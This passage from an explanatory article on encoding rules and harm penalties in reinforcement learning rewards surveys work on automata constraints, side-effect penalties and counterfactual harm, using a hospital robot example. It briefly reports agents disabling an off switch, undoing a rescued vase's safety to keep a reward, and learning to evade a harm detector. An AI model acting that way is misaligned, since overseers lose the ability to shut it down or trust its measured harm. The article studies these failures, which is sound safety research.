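| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | Violation |

The designer penalises the record's "violation" value and treats it as "contaminated" from then on, so each further visit to the nursery counts as a new violation. The robot must be able to observe the record. Otherwise, two visits to the nursery could look identical to it but only one would be penalised, which would break the Markov condition.

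In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) built constraints like this for video game agents and simulated robots. One function translates each step into a symbol, such as "left" or "right". An automaton reads the symbols, and a second function assigns a cost to each of the automaton's states. Their rule against dithering, for example, forbids moving left, right, left and right in succession, or the reverse. The agent's neural network receives the automaton's current state along with the usual observations.

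The automaton also helps with learning, because it shows how close the agent is to a violation. Quint and colleagues penalised the agent for moving towards a violation and returned the lost reward when it moved away. The delivery robot would lose a little reward when it entered the isolation ward and get it back when it disinfected.

The software can also use the same automaton to ban actions that would break the rule. Before each action, it simulates the automaton one step ahead. If the agent's first choice would break the rule, the software tries the agent's next best choice. Quint and colleagues tested both the penalty and the ban in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The table gives the average score per episode, followed by violations per 100 steps.

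| Rule | Agent without the rule | Penalty | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not move the same way four times running | 272; 13.59 | 297; 0.45 | 302; 0 |
| Keep the paddle near the ball | 272; 13.40 | 315; 6.15 | 218; 0 |

The first rule didn't lower the agent's score, either as a ban or as a penalty. Under the second rule, the agent scored far more with a penalty than with a ban, but with the penalty it broke the rule about six times in every 100 steps. The penalty was small, so breaking the rule was sometimes worthwhile. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose the penalty's settings to minimise violations and the ban's to maximise the score.

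They also used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid, to compare agents that could observe the automaton's state with agents that could not. Observing it reduced the cost accumulated during training in 11 of 12 tasks. Quint and colleagues report that observing it was better overall in 6, meaning that neither return nor cost was worse and at least one was better. Their figures support that count for cost accumulated during training, but observing it was better overall in only 4 when judged by violations at the end of training. The automaton in these tasks recorded the distance to the nearest hazard, so the results suggest that the extra information helps learning but are little evidence about rules on past conduct.

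Writing automata by hand becomes tedious as rules get longer. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) presents software that turns formulas in temporal logic into reward monitors, which are automata that output a reward at every step. Temporal logic is a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A Boolean monitor treats the formula as true or false, while a quantitative monitor gives it a value between 0 and 1. The quantitative monitor stores running minimums and maximums in registers, so the value of "always balanced" is the lowest degree of balance so far.

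If the agent breaks a safety formula, the monitor fixes its reward at zero or a negative constant for the rest of the episode. Adalat and Belardinelli give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light and should not be able to get back to a positive return. But the car then receives the same reward whether it runs a second red light or drives carefully. A penalty for each violation would still discourage it from running the second light.

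A rule that a designer can express may still be hard for an agent to learn from. Adalat and Belardinelli compared their monitors with the hand-written rewards of twelve test environments. In nine of them, the hand-written reward led to higher average task completion than the quantitative monitor. In Island Navigation, a small safety test, average completion was 96.8% with the hand-written reward and 76.7% with the monitor. This may be partly because the monitors used only information available to the agent, while some hand-written rewards used more.

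### What the larger state space costs

Each independent yes-or-no record doubles the number of states, so ten of them multiply it by 1,024. An agent that stores a value for every state has to learn about each combination separately. Neural networks can generalise between similar states, but they still have to learn what the record means. Quint and colleagues noticed worse performance at the very start of training, while the network was learning to represent the automaton's state.

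Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the number of states and transitions in their quantitative monitor grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. This count excludes the values in the monitor's registers, which are real numbers. Later rewards depend on these values, so an agent may need to observe them as well.

### Consequentialising in ethics

Philosophers use a similar construction when they consequentialise a moral theory. They restate it so that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and rank outcomes so that the theory's verdicts about which acts are right stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with the view that acts are right if they accord with God's will, as expressed in the Ten Commandments. The restated theory ranks every outcome in which the agent keeps the commandments above every outcome in which the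 agent breaks one. The same lies and murders are still wrong, but for a different reason. The restatement works because it counts the act as part of its own outcome, much as the extra bit makes a strike part of the state.

Philosophers do this for different reasons. Douglas Portmore wants to keep the appeal of judging acts by outcomes while avoiding utilitarianism's harsher verdicts. James Dreier hopes to show that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant. Seth Lazar wants to use decision theory to work out what a deontological theory implies when the agent is uncertain about the facts. Lazar's reason is the closest to an engineer's, since he can use the restated theory without believing its explanation of why acts are wrong.

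If every theory could be restated like this, it would be trivial to call a theory consequentialist. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories resist. He describes a choice as an agent, i, facing a finite set A of possible worlds, each the outcome of one available act. A theory selects the worlds that are right to bring about, R_i(A). It is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the right options are always the highest-ranked ones available. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

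- **Agent neutrality:** R_i(A) = R_j(A), so the right options do not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** R_i(A) is never empty, so at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y cannot be right in any other choice where x is available.

Side constraints are not agent-neutral. Suppose Anna violates someone's rights in one world and Ben does so in another. Under a side constraint, Anna must choose the second world and Ben must choose the first, so a single ranking of the worlds cannot represent the constraint for both of them.

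A similar problem, which Brown does not discuss, arises with time. On Nozick's view, a person must not kill one innocent on Monday even to avoid killing two on Tuesday. So on Monday the person should choose the world with Tuesday's two killings, but on Tuesday they should choose the world with Monday's one killing. The Tuesday choice is imaginary, since nobody can choose on Tuesday what happened on Monday, but Brown allows imaginary choices in his argument about agents.

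Absolute prohibitions can create moral dilemmas. If a theory always forbids violating rights, and every available act violates somebody's rights, every act is wrong. A consequentialist theory has to permit at least one act, because a complete ranking of a finite set of options has at least one at the top.

Brown's counterexample to dominance is a theory on which an option is right if its total well-being is at least 80% of the highest available total, and wrong otherwise. If the options have totals of 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96 and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, so the option worth 80 becomes right even though the option worth 100 is still available.

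### Replies to Brown

The usual reply to the first counterexample is to give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. He has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he can rank the outcome in which the other two break theirs above the one in which he breaks his. Brown objects that such a ranking is never unique. No choice depends on how an outcome for Abe compares with an outcome for Bert, so changing those comparisons wouldn't change any verdict. This objection matters only to someone who needs exactly one ranking, not to a philosopher who will accept any ranking with the right verdicts.

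Mark Schroeder objects to the reply for a different reason, arguing that "good relative to Abe" is a technical notion that people have no grasp of before doing theory, so it cannot inherit the appeal of the idea that it is always permissible to do what is best. Portmore appeals instead to what the agent has most reason to prefer, which is a more familiar notion. Parents, for example, may reasonably prefer their own child's safety to another child's.

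Benjamin Sachs points out that a deontologist could accept the same ranking. Portmore's later version therefore adds that an act is right because of the agent's reasons for preferring its outcome. The two sides can then disagree about why an act is right, but this makes no difference to what a robot does.

Another reply, *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, keeps a single ranking for everyone. It discusses a case from Schroeder in which Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill one person to prevent the other two from killing. A constraint on killing requires "Jens and Franz kill" to rank above "Hans kills", and "Hans and Franz kill" to rank above "Jens kills". But one killing is also better than two. The ranking is therefore circular, because "Jens and Franz kill" is better than "Hans kills", which is better than "Hans and Franz kill", which is better than "Jens kills", which is better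 than "Jens and Franz kill".

The article avoids the circularity by distinguishing the first-person (*de se*) thought "I kill" from "Hans kills", even when Hans is the one thinking both. It compares this to Lois Lane, who has reason to phone Superman rather than Clark Kent because she does not know they are the same man. Only Hans can think of his own killing as "I kill", so this outcome is among his options and nobody else's. A single ranking can then place every "I kill" below any pair of killings by others without contradiction. The article acknowledges that consistency alone does not justify the ranking. Its approach also requires a theory that judges acts by how their outcomes appear to the agent, which not all consequentialists accept.

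### Which limits apply to a single robot

Agent-relativity causes no difficulty for one robot with its own reward, but it does for a fleet with a shared reward. Suppose three robots share a reward that falls by 1,000 whenever any of them strikes someone. One robot will then strike a person if that stops the other two from each striking someone, because −1,000 is better than −2,000. If each robot's reward depends only on the bit that records its own strikes, it holds back, because 0 is better than −1,000. An engineer can write a separate reward function for each robot, whereas Brown's consequentialist needs a single standard of good for everybody.

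Time-relativity does carry over, because the return adds up strikes over the whole episode. In the failing-brakes case, if every collision sets the bit, the robot still steers into the one person, because that incurs a penalty of 1,000, while rolling into the other two in turn incurs 2,000. The designer can match a ban on steering into people by making the bit record only strikes that the robot could have avoided at that moment. The robot then does not steer, because rolling into people without brakes incurs no penalty.

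The limit on moral dilemmas also applies here. With finitely many actions, at least one always has the highest expected return, so no penalty can make them all wrong. A ban can leave the robot with no permitted action, in which case its software needs a fallback. Quint and colleagues didn't need one because their rules always left a permitted action. Always having a least bad option is probably an advantage in a hospital robot, and the bit still records that the robot struck someone.

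Dominance matters only if the state omits the available options. A robot told to accept any route at least 80% as good as the best is allowed to use a slow corridor when the lift is broken but not when it is working. If the state includes whether the lift works, the penalty can depend on it.

Rules about probability are harder to rewrite because they concern the policy as a whole. An automaton can record whether the robot struck someone during an episode, but it cannot record whether the chance of a strike was below 0.01, because a single episode either contains a strike or doesn't.

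### Deriving duties from rewards

Researchers have also worked in the opposite direction, deriving rules from rewards. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) defines a logic called expected act utilitarianism, in which an agent ought to ensure something if every action with the highest expected value guarantees it. Despite its name, the logic applies to any reward function, even one that doesn't measure welfare.

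Under the delivery robot's original reward, the short corridor is the best choice, so the robot "ought" to ensure that the chance of injury is at least 0.1. With a penalty of 100 for each injury, the long corridor is best, and the robot ought to ensure that the chance is at most 0.01. The first obligation is plainly not a moral one, but a designer who saw it written out would know that the reward needed changing. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas intend the logic for this kind of debugging. An agent may have thousands of obligations, many of them trivial, so their software uses the designer's feedback to search for interesting ones. The logic rules out conflicting obligations because some action is always best, which is much the same reason that Brown's definition rules out dilemmas.

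Makarova and Abbas use this logic to constrain an agent in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A norm might require the agent to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85. The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm and goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it calculates the probability of satisfying the norm for each action and discards actions that fall below the required level. It then picks the remaining action with the highest value and changes the policy only if this improves the return. It stops when no single allowed change would improve the return.

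In a test with four states, the algorithm raised the value of the starting state from 69.98 to 71.05, the best possible under the norm. In a six-state model of a robot on a grid, it stopped at 26.03 because no single change led to an improvement, although the best policy was worth 78.71. Makarova and Abbas then had the algorithm sometimes pick a permitted action at random. With the most successful setting, it found the best policy for the hazard norm in 42 of 100 runs.

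The published algorithm also has a flaw, because it checks the probability separately in each state. Suppose a norm requires a delivery with probability at least 0.4, and a robot reaches a junction half the time and otherwise gets stuck. A safe turn at the junction always leads to a delivery, so the probability from the start is 0.5. A more profitable turn leads to a delivery with probability 0.4. The algorithm accepts this turn because 0.4 meets the requirement at the junction, but the probability from the start falls to 0.2. The published proof that every update preserves the norm does not account for this case, so a designer should recalculate the probability from the starting state after each change.

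Makarova and Abbas also raise a puzzle about where their norms come from. In expected act utilitarianism, duties follow from values, so a norm should correspond to a second reward, separate from the one for the robot's task. They never construct this second reward. They cite work showing that no step-by-step reward can capture certain temporal logic requirements, and they suspect this applies to their own norms. If so, the designer would have to assign values to whole histories, using a logical formula to decide which histories should get high values. But the values were supposed to explain the duty, and the designer would have to state the duty first to assign them.

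## Deciding which states count as bad

A designer has to decide which states are bad before penalising them. For the delivery robot, the bad state so far has been "patient injured", with a penalty of 100 per injured person. This definition doesn't specify, for example, whether a bruise is an injury, how the robot's software detects an injury, or whether an injury counts if it would have happened without the robot.

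### A set of bad states or a count of harm

The simplest definition is a set of bad states, so that every state is either bad or not. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) leaves the engineer to supply the set. Its examples include a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. In the paper's calculations, an agent that enters the set never leaves it and receives a reward of −C at every later step.

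A set of bad states works well when the agent can avoid all of them, but badly when some harm is unavoidable. Suppose the hospital applies a single penalty of 100 if anyone is injured. Like a ban on the state, this penalty does not distinguish between one injury and two, so in the bystander case the robot chooses based on deliveries and steps. If the penalty instead continues from the first injury onwards, as it does for Thomas and colleagues, discounting makes penalties that start later count for less. A robot with failing brakes would therefore roll into two people in a moment rather than steer into one now. After the first injury, it would also have no reason to limit the damage, like the self-driving car that had already run a red light.

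A graded penalty grows with the harm. The designer might set it at 5 for a bruise and 100 for a broken hip, so that the robot always loses less reward for the lesser harm. But the robot also loses less reward for causing nineteen bruises than for one broken hip, so the designer has to be willing to defend that trade-off. Defining a set of bad states requires only a threshold, but the robot then loses no reward for harm below it. If "injured" means "needs treatment", for example, the robot can cause any number of minor bruises without penalty.

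### Irrecoverable states

Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself bad but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to a bad state. They illustrate this with two cars approaching a pedestrian. One is so close and so fast that it will hit him even if it brakes at once, while the other is far enough back to slow down in time.

Suppose the delivery robot moves at up to 3 cells per step and can reduce its speed by 1 each step. If it is moving at full speed and a patient is standing 3 cells ahead, the state is irrecoverable, because even if the robot brakes immediately, it covers 2 cells on the first step and 1 on the next, and hits the patient. If the patient is 4 cells ahead, the robot can stop one cell short.

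To list every irrecoverable state, a designer would need to know how the robot's brakes, load and floor surface affect its stopping distance. The list is unnecessary if the robot looks far enough ahead. Suppose the patient is 6 cells away and the robot is moving at full speed. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it will be 3 cells away, so a robot that looks only one step ahead detects no collision. A robot that looks three steps ahead finds that every continuation after keeping its speed ends in a collision, whereas braking now leaves it 4 cells away at a speed of 2, with room to stop. A large enough penalty on the collision alone therefore keeps the robot out of the irrecoverable state, and Thomas and colleagues derive how large the penalty must be.

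Their argument assumes a fixed number of steps within which any irrecoverable state leads to a bad one, whatever the agent does. For a car, this is roughly the time it takes to stop. In their experiments the agent looked 10 steps ahead, which worked slightly better than 5. Looking much further makes the predictions less accurate, because the agent bases each one on the last and the errors build up.

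This assumption fails for slow harms. If the robot carries an infection into the nursery on its wheels, the first baby may fall ill days later, far beyond any practical horizon. The designer then has to name an earlier state as bad, such as "contaminated wheels in the nursery", and accept that the penalty will sometimes apply when nobody falls ill.

Thomas and colleagues also assume that each action has exactly one result. When results are random, few states are strictly irrecoverable, because there is nearly always some chance of escape. A more useful measure is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve. In the runaway cart case, this probability is 0.1. Without a cart it is 0, because the robot can park.

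### What detects a bad state

Simulation software has access to the exact state. Thomas and colleagues tested four simulated robots, and the simulator recorded a violation when a robot fell over or, in one case, when its head touched the ground. In a hospital, a robot's reward can reflect an injury only through a bumper, a camera or a nurse's report. Training teaches the robot to avoid whatever triggers these signals, so in practice they define the bad state.

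If the only detector is a bumper that registers one injury in five, the average penalty per injury falls from 100 to 20. The return is then 5 for the short corridor and 3.7 for the long one, so the robot goes back to the short corridor. It prefers the long corridor only if the average penalty per injury is above about 34, so the bumper has to register more than a third of injuries.

The designer could raise the penalty to 500 to compensate for a detector that misses injuries equally often everywhere, but this does not help if the detector works better in some places than in others. If the hospital has cameras only in the long corridor, the robot is penalised only for injuries there, so it will take the short corridor however large the penalty is.

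False alarms distort the choice in the other direction. If a swinging door sets off the bumper on three in every hundred trips through the long corridor, the return from that route falls from 2.9 to −0.1, so the robot parks instead. A hospital might conclude that its penalty was too high, even though the bumper's false alarms caused the problem.

The robot also chooses its actions from what its sensors show, which may not be enough to identify the state. A curtained bay looks the same whether it is empty or a patient is about to step out, so the robot can respond only to the average penalty over the two cases. If one curtain in twenty hides a patient whom the robot would hit at full speed, the expected penalty for passing at full speed is 5. The robot will slow down if this adds three steps, but not if it adds six.

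The detector can use different sensors from the robot. During training in a simulator, the software can use the exact state to decide when to apply the penalty, while the robot sees only camera images and learns which ones tend to come before an injury. After deployment, the hospital could detect injuries with incident reports or ceiling cameras. If it has neither, the designer can base the penalty on the robot's estimate of the probability that someone is hurt, but any error in that estimate then becomes an error in what counts as harm. An agent may also learn to avoid detection without avoiding the harm.

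### Harm that would have happened anyway

When a runaway cart is in the corridor, a parked robot has an expected penalty of 80 even though it has done nothing. A designer who finds this unreasonable can compare the outcome to a baseline, such as what would have happened if the robot had stayed parked.

Subtracting the baseline does not by itself change what the robot does. If parking is the baseline, the subtraction adds 80 to every option's return, raising it from −3 to 77 for the short corridor, from −76.1 to 3.9 for the long one and from −80 to 0 for parking. The short corridor leads by the same margin as before. A baseline affects the choice only if the designer treats increases in harm differently from decreases, or if the baseline depends on what the robot has already done.

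Research on side effects does both. A side effect is a change to the environment that the agent's task did not require. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the examples are a vase and an omelette. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase in its path, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Instead of listing vases among the bad states, the designer subtracts a general penalty from the reward at each step:

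r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the benefit of saving a few steps, but a high enough reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs.

### What each baseline made the agents do

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares.

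| Baseline | The agent's effect is measured against | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Stops other changes, including other people's actions |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing all episode | Undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action | Neither of these |

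In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three deviation measures led the agent to take the dish off the belt. Once the person eats the dish, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent receives a penalty for something the person did. Both inaction baselines include the meal, and the agent left the dish alone when either was used.

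In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, many versions of the penalty led the agent to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. Stepwise inaction avoids this because the agent receives a penalty for the rescue only once, and from then on the baseline contains an intact vase.

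Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the best, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these failures. They compared the penalties in only three small worlds and do not claim to have found every bad incentive.

Stepwise inaction needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. The software therefore has to compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The penalty for putting the vase on the belt then includes the later breakage.

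Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Similarly, if a delivery robot has stopped across the door of a resuscitation room, its baseline is to stay there, so the side-effect penalty gives it no reason to move.

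### Measuring the deviation

The simplest measure of deviation depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Any irreversible change therefore brings the maximum penalty, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in the Box world, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path involves pushing the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. The agent cannot restore the exact starting position either way, so the penalty was the same and the agent pushed the box into the corner.

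Relative reachability compares how easily the agent can reach every possible state:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over all states s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent can certainly reach y, 0 if it cannot, and between 0 and 1 if the route is uncertain or the designer discounts long routes. Moving a box into a corner makes many more states unreachable than moving it to the right, and with this measure the agent took the longer path.

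The relative reachability penalty increases with damage, but not in proportion to it. Suppose vases can be broken but not repaired, and we ignore everything else in the room. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking a hundred raises it to almost 1. If the vases were patients, each injury would add half as much to the penalty as the one before. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using weights learned from human feedback, but setting those weights would bring back much of the work of deciding which states are bad.

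### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the assumption that the designer's reward function is probably wrong and will need correcting. Damage done before then may be permanent. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes it harder to produce anything the designer might later want. Their method, attainable utility preservation, therefore penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals:

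Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each i is an auxiliary reward function for some other goal. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect under that function if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing. The software divides the penalty by a scale, which is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). It then multiplies the result by a strength λ and subtracts it from the ordinary reward.

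The auxiliary functions can be random. The experiments used 30 by default, but as few as five were enough to avoid side effects. This works because many goals depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin others.

The team tested the method in five gridworlds and then changed one design choice at a time. In the table, "pass" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Crate near a corner | Person in the way | Off switch | Vase on a belt | Pallet moving to a person |
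|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty for decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The version of relative reachability in this table used the inaction baseline, which explains its failure with the vase. The failures with the off switch show why the full method penalises increases as well as decreases. Shutdown would leave the agent unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue goals compared with doing nothing, and penalising only decreases does not discourage this. The result for the starting-state baseline is less certain, because Krakovna and colleagues found that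 agents with that baseline did not disable the switch in their version of the same world.

Penalising increases can discourage the hospital robot from protecting the patient. If the robot blocks the runaway cart, it keeps open many states in which the patient is uninjured and which would otherwise have been lost. Attainable utility preservation penalises this as a change. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it neither penalises nor rewards the rescue.

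The pallet world has almost the same layout as the cart case, with something moving towards a person and an agent that can stop it. Turner and colleagues count stopping the pallet as a failure because workers should be able to get on with their jobs, whereas the hospital would want the robot to stop the cart. A penalty built from random goals cannot distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what the person wants. Nothing in its design makes a patient count for more than a crate, either. These methods can therefore add protection against damage nobody thought to list, but they can't replace an explicit penalty for injuring people.

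These methods are also hard to apply outside small worlds. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment, concluded that both methods needed further research before use in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then reported that a single random auxiliary function let an agent finish its task and avoid many side effects with modest overhead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the same basic formula with a chosen baseline action in place of doing nothing, and still counts change in both directions.

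### Counterfactual harm

Side-effect penalties measure changes to the world. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) instead measures how much worse off a person is than they would have been if the agent had taken a default action.

For example, a disease might kill half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive under either treatment, so a penalty on deaths would rate them equally. But 10 of the 20 people the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is 0.

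For an action a, a context x and an outcome y, the harm compared with a default action ā is:

h = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over the outcomes y\* that might have followed the default action, given what actually happened. U is the person's utility, or how good the outcome is for them. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default action. The agent maximises U − λh, where λ is its degree of harm aversion. At λ = 0 it maximises utility alone. At higher values it accepts one unit of harm only if that brings at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

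Richens and colleagues applied this to a model of how the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms, fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose somewhat below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses this trade, and may reduce or cancel the investment, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never lowers her expected return, since the market's losses would have happened anyway.

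The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the outcomes of both actions for the same person. In the cart case, the hospital might know that a patient is injured with probability 0.8 if the robot parks and 0.1 if it enters the short corridor. It can't tell from these figures how many of the patients injured when the robot enters would have escaped injury if it had parked. If the two risks are independent, the harm from entering is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Richens and colleagues therefore assume that the designer has a causal model of the situation, including how each outcome depends on chance, and that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

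### Where doing and allowing come apart

The "max(0, …)" separates harm the robot causes from harm it allows, because it counts the people the robot makes worse off but ignores those it could have made better off. Comparing the robot with inaction is not enough alone, since subtracting the same 80 from every option leaves the robot's choice unchanged.

Suppose the robot has nothing to deliver when the cart starts rolling. With a penalty of 100 for every injury, entering the short corridor has a return of −12, for two steps and a 0.1 risk of injury, and parking has a return of −80, so the robot enters and blocks the cart. If the hospital penalises only counterfactual harm, with parking as the default and independent risks, entering has a return of −4 and parking has a return of 0, so the robot stays where it is and the cart probably hits the patient.

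Richens and colleagues avoid this result by keeping ordinary utility in the formula and adding extra weight for harm. With λ at 1, entering returns −14 and parking still returns −80, so the robot blocks the cart. Their agent treats causing harm as worse than allowing it, but still counts the harm it allows.

The same weight changes the bystander case, provided the designer calculates harm separately for each person. Knocking down the bystander then has a return of −100 − 100λ, and holding back has a return of −200, so the robot holds back if λ is above 1. It would knock the bystander down to save twelve people unless λ were above 11. If the designer first added everyone's utility together, the formula would give a harm of zero, because the group as a whole is better off.

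The default action matters as much as the formula. Richens and colleagues discuss a passing bystander who does not treat a patient. If the default is "no treatment", the bystander followed it and caused no harm. For a doctor with a duty to treat, the default is "treat", so the same omission counts as harm. The designer therefore has to decide what the robot owes patients before calculating harm. For example, if the hospital makes "block runaway carts" the default, a robot that stays parked instead of blocking a cart harms the patient.

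Comparing an outcome with a default can miss harm that the robot causes. If the robot runs into a patient whom the cart would have hit a second later, the patient is no worse off than if the robot had parked, so the formula assigns no harm. For such cases, Richens and colleagues offer a version that follows only some causal paths. It compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the robot had parked while the cart behaved as it actually did, and so attributes the injury to the robot.

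Neither the path-specific measure of harm nor the total measure suits every case. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who steals $1 and thereby prevents a worse thief from stealing $2 with a person who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but they judge that the thief harms the victim and that the shooter, overall, does not harm the captive. They use the path-specific measure for the thief and the total measure for the shooter. The designer therefore has to make a moral judgement in each case about which measure to use.

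### Whether a state penalty can capture counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, as every reward of the form R(s,a,s′) does. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative is at least as good for the person on average and causes less expected harm. They prove that, under mild conditions, any factual objective will favour a strictly harmful action after some change in how outcomes come about, even if the agent retrains after the change. An agent that maximises U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is above 0, never favours a strictly harmful action.

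This limits how far rules can be rewritten as penalties on states. A designer can add a bit to the state to record that the robot struck someone, because the software can observe this. To record whether the person would otherwise have been safe, the software would need a causal model that stayed accurate as the hospital changed.

The theorem is a weaker objection to ordinary penalties than it may sound. It proves that a harmful change exists but does not establish how likely one is. It also matters only to someone who accepts this definition of harm. A utilitarian would consider the two treatments that each save 80 patients in 100 equally good, and would not count it as a failure if an agent picked the one that kills 10 people who would have lived.

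### Penalising harm relative to a reference action

Richens and colleagues deal mainly with single decisions. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions. They replace the outcome Yₜ at each step with:

Rₜ(a) = Yₜ(a) − β × HR(Xₜ; a, a′)

Xₜ is the current state, a′ is a reference action, and β is the strength of the penalty. HR is the harm rate, the probability that the person does worse under action a than they would have under a′. In an invented example with four patients and two time steps, giving everyone surgery at both steps produces a total outcome of 30 and a harm rate of one half. Surgery followed by medication lowers the total to 29 but halves the harm rate.

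The harm rate measures how often people do worse, not how much worse, so a slight headache counts the same as a stroke. A designer who cares about severity can instead use Li and colleagues' harm value, which is the average size of the loss. The harm rate also favours the reference action. If another treatment has the same average result but affects individuals differently, half the patients will do worse on it under the normal distributions that Li and colleagues use. That treatment therefore carries a penalty of 0.5β, although the other half do better.

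The method works from existing records. The software estimates the harm rate for each recorded decision, subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome, and then applies a standard learning algorithm to the adjusted data. This requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. It also requires a guess at ρ, the correlation between how a person would do under each action, which the data cannot reveal. With normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is:

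HR = Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

Here r and r′ are the average outcomes under the two actions, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The harm rate can depend heavily on the guess for ρ. If the new treatment is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24% at ρ = 0, 16% at ρ = 0.5 and about 1% at ρ = 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

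They tested the method on records of HIV treatment with four drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. They call the data real-world, but the 8,916 patients are synthetic. The ranges in the table cover three values of ρ.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment as recorded | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Learned, ignoring harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned, β = 3 | 5.317–5.701 | 0.122–0.130 |
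| Learned, β = 5 | 5.085–5.246 | 0.081–0.113 |
| Learned, β = 7 | 4.901–5.095 | 0.065–0.077 |

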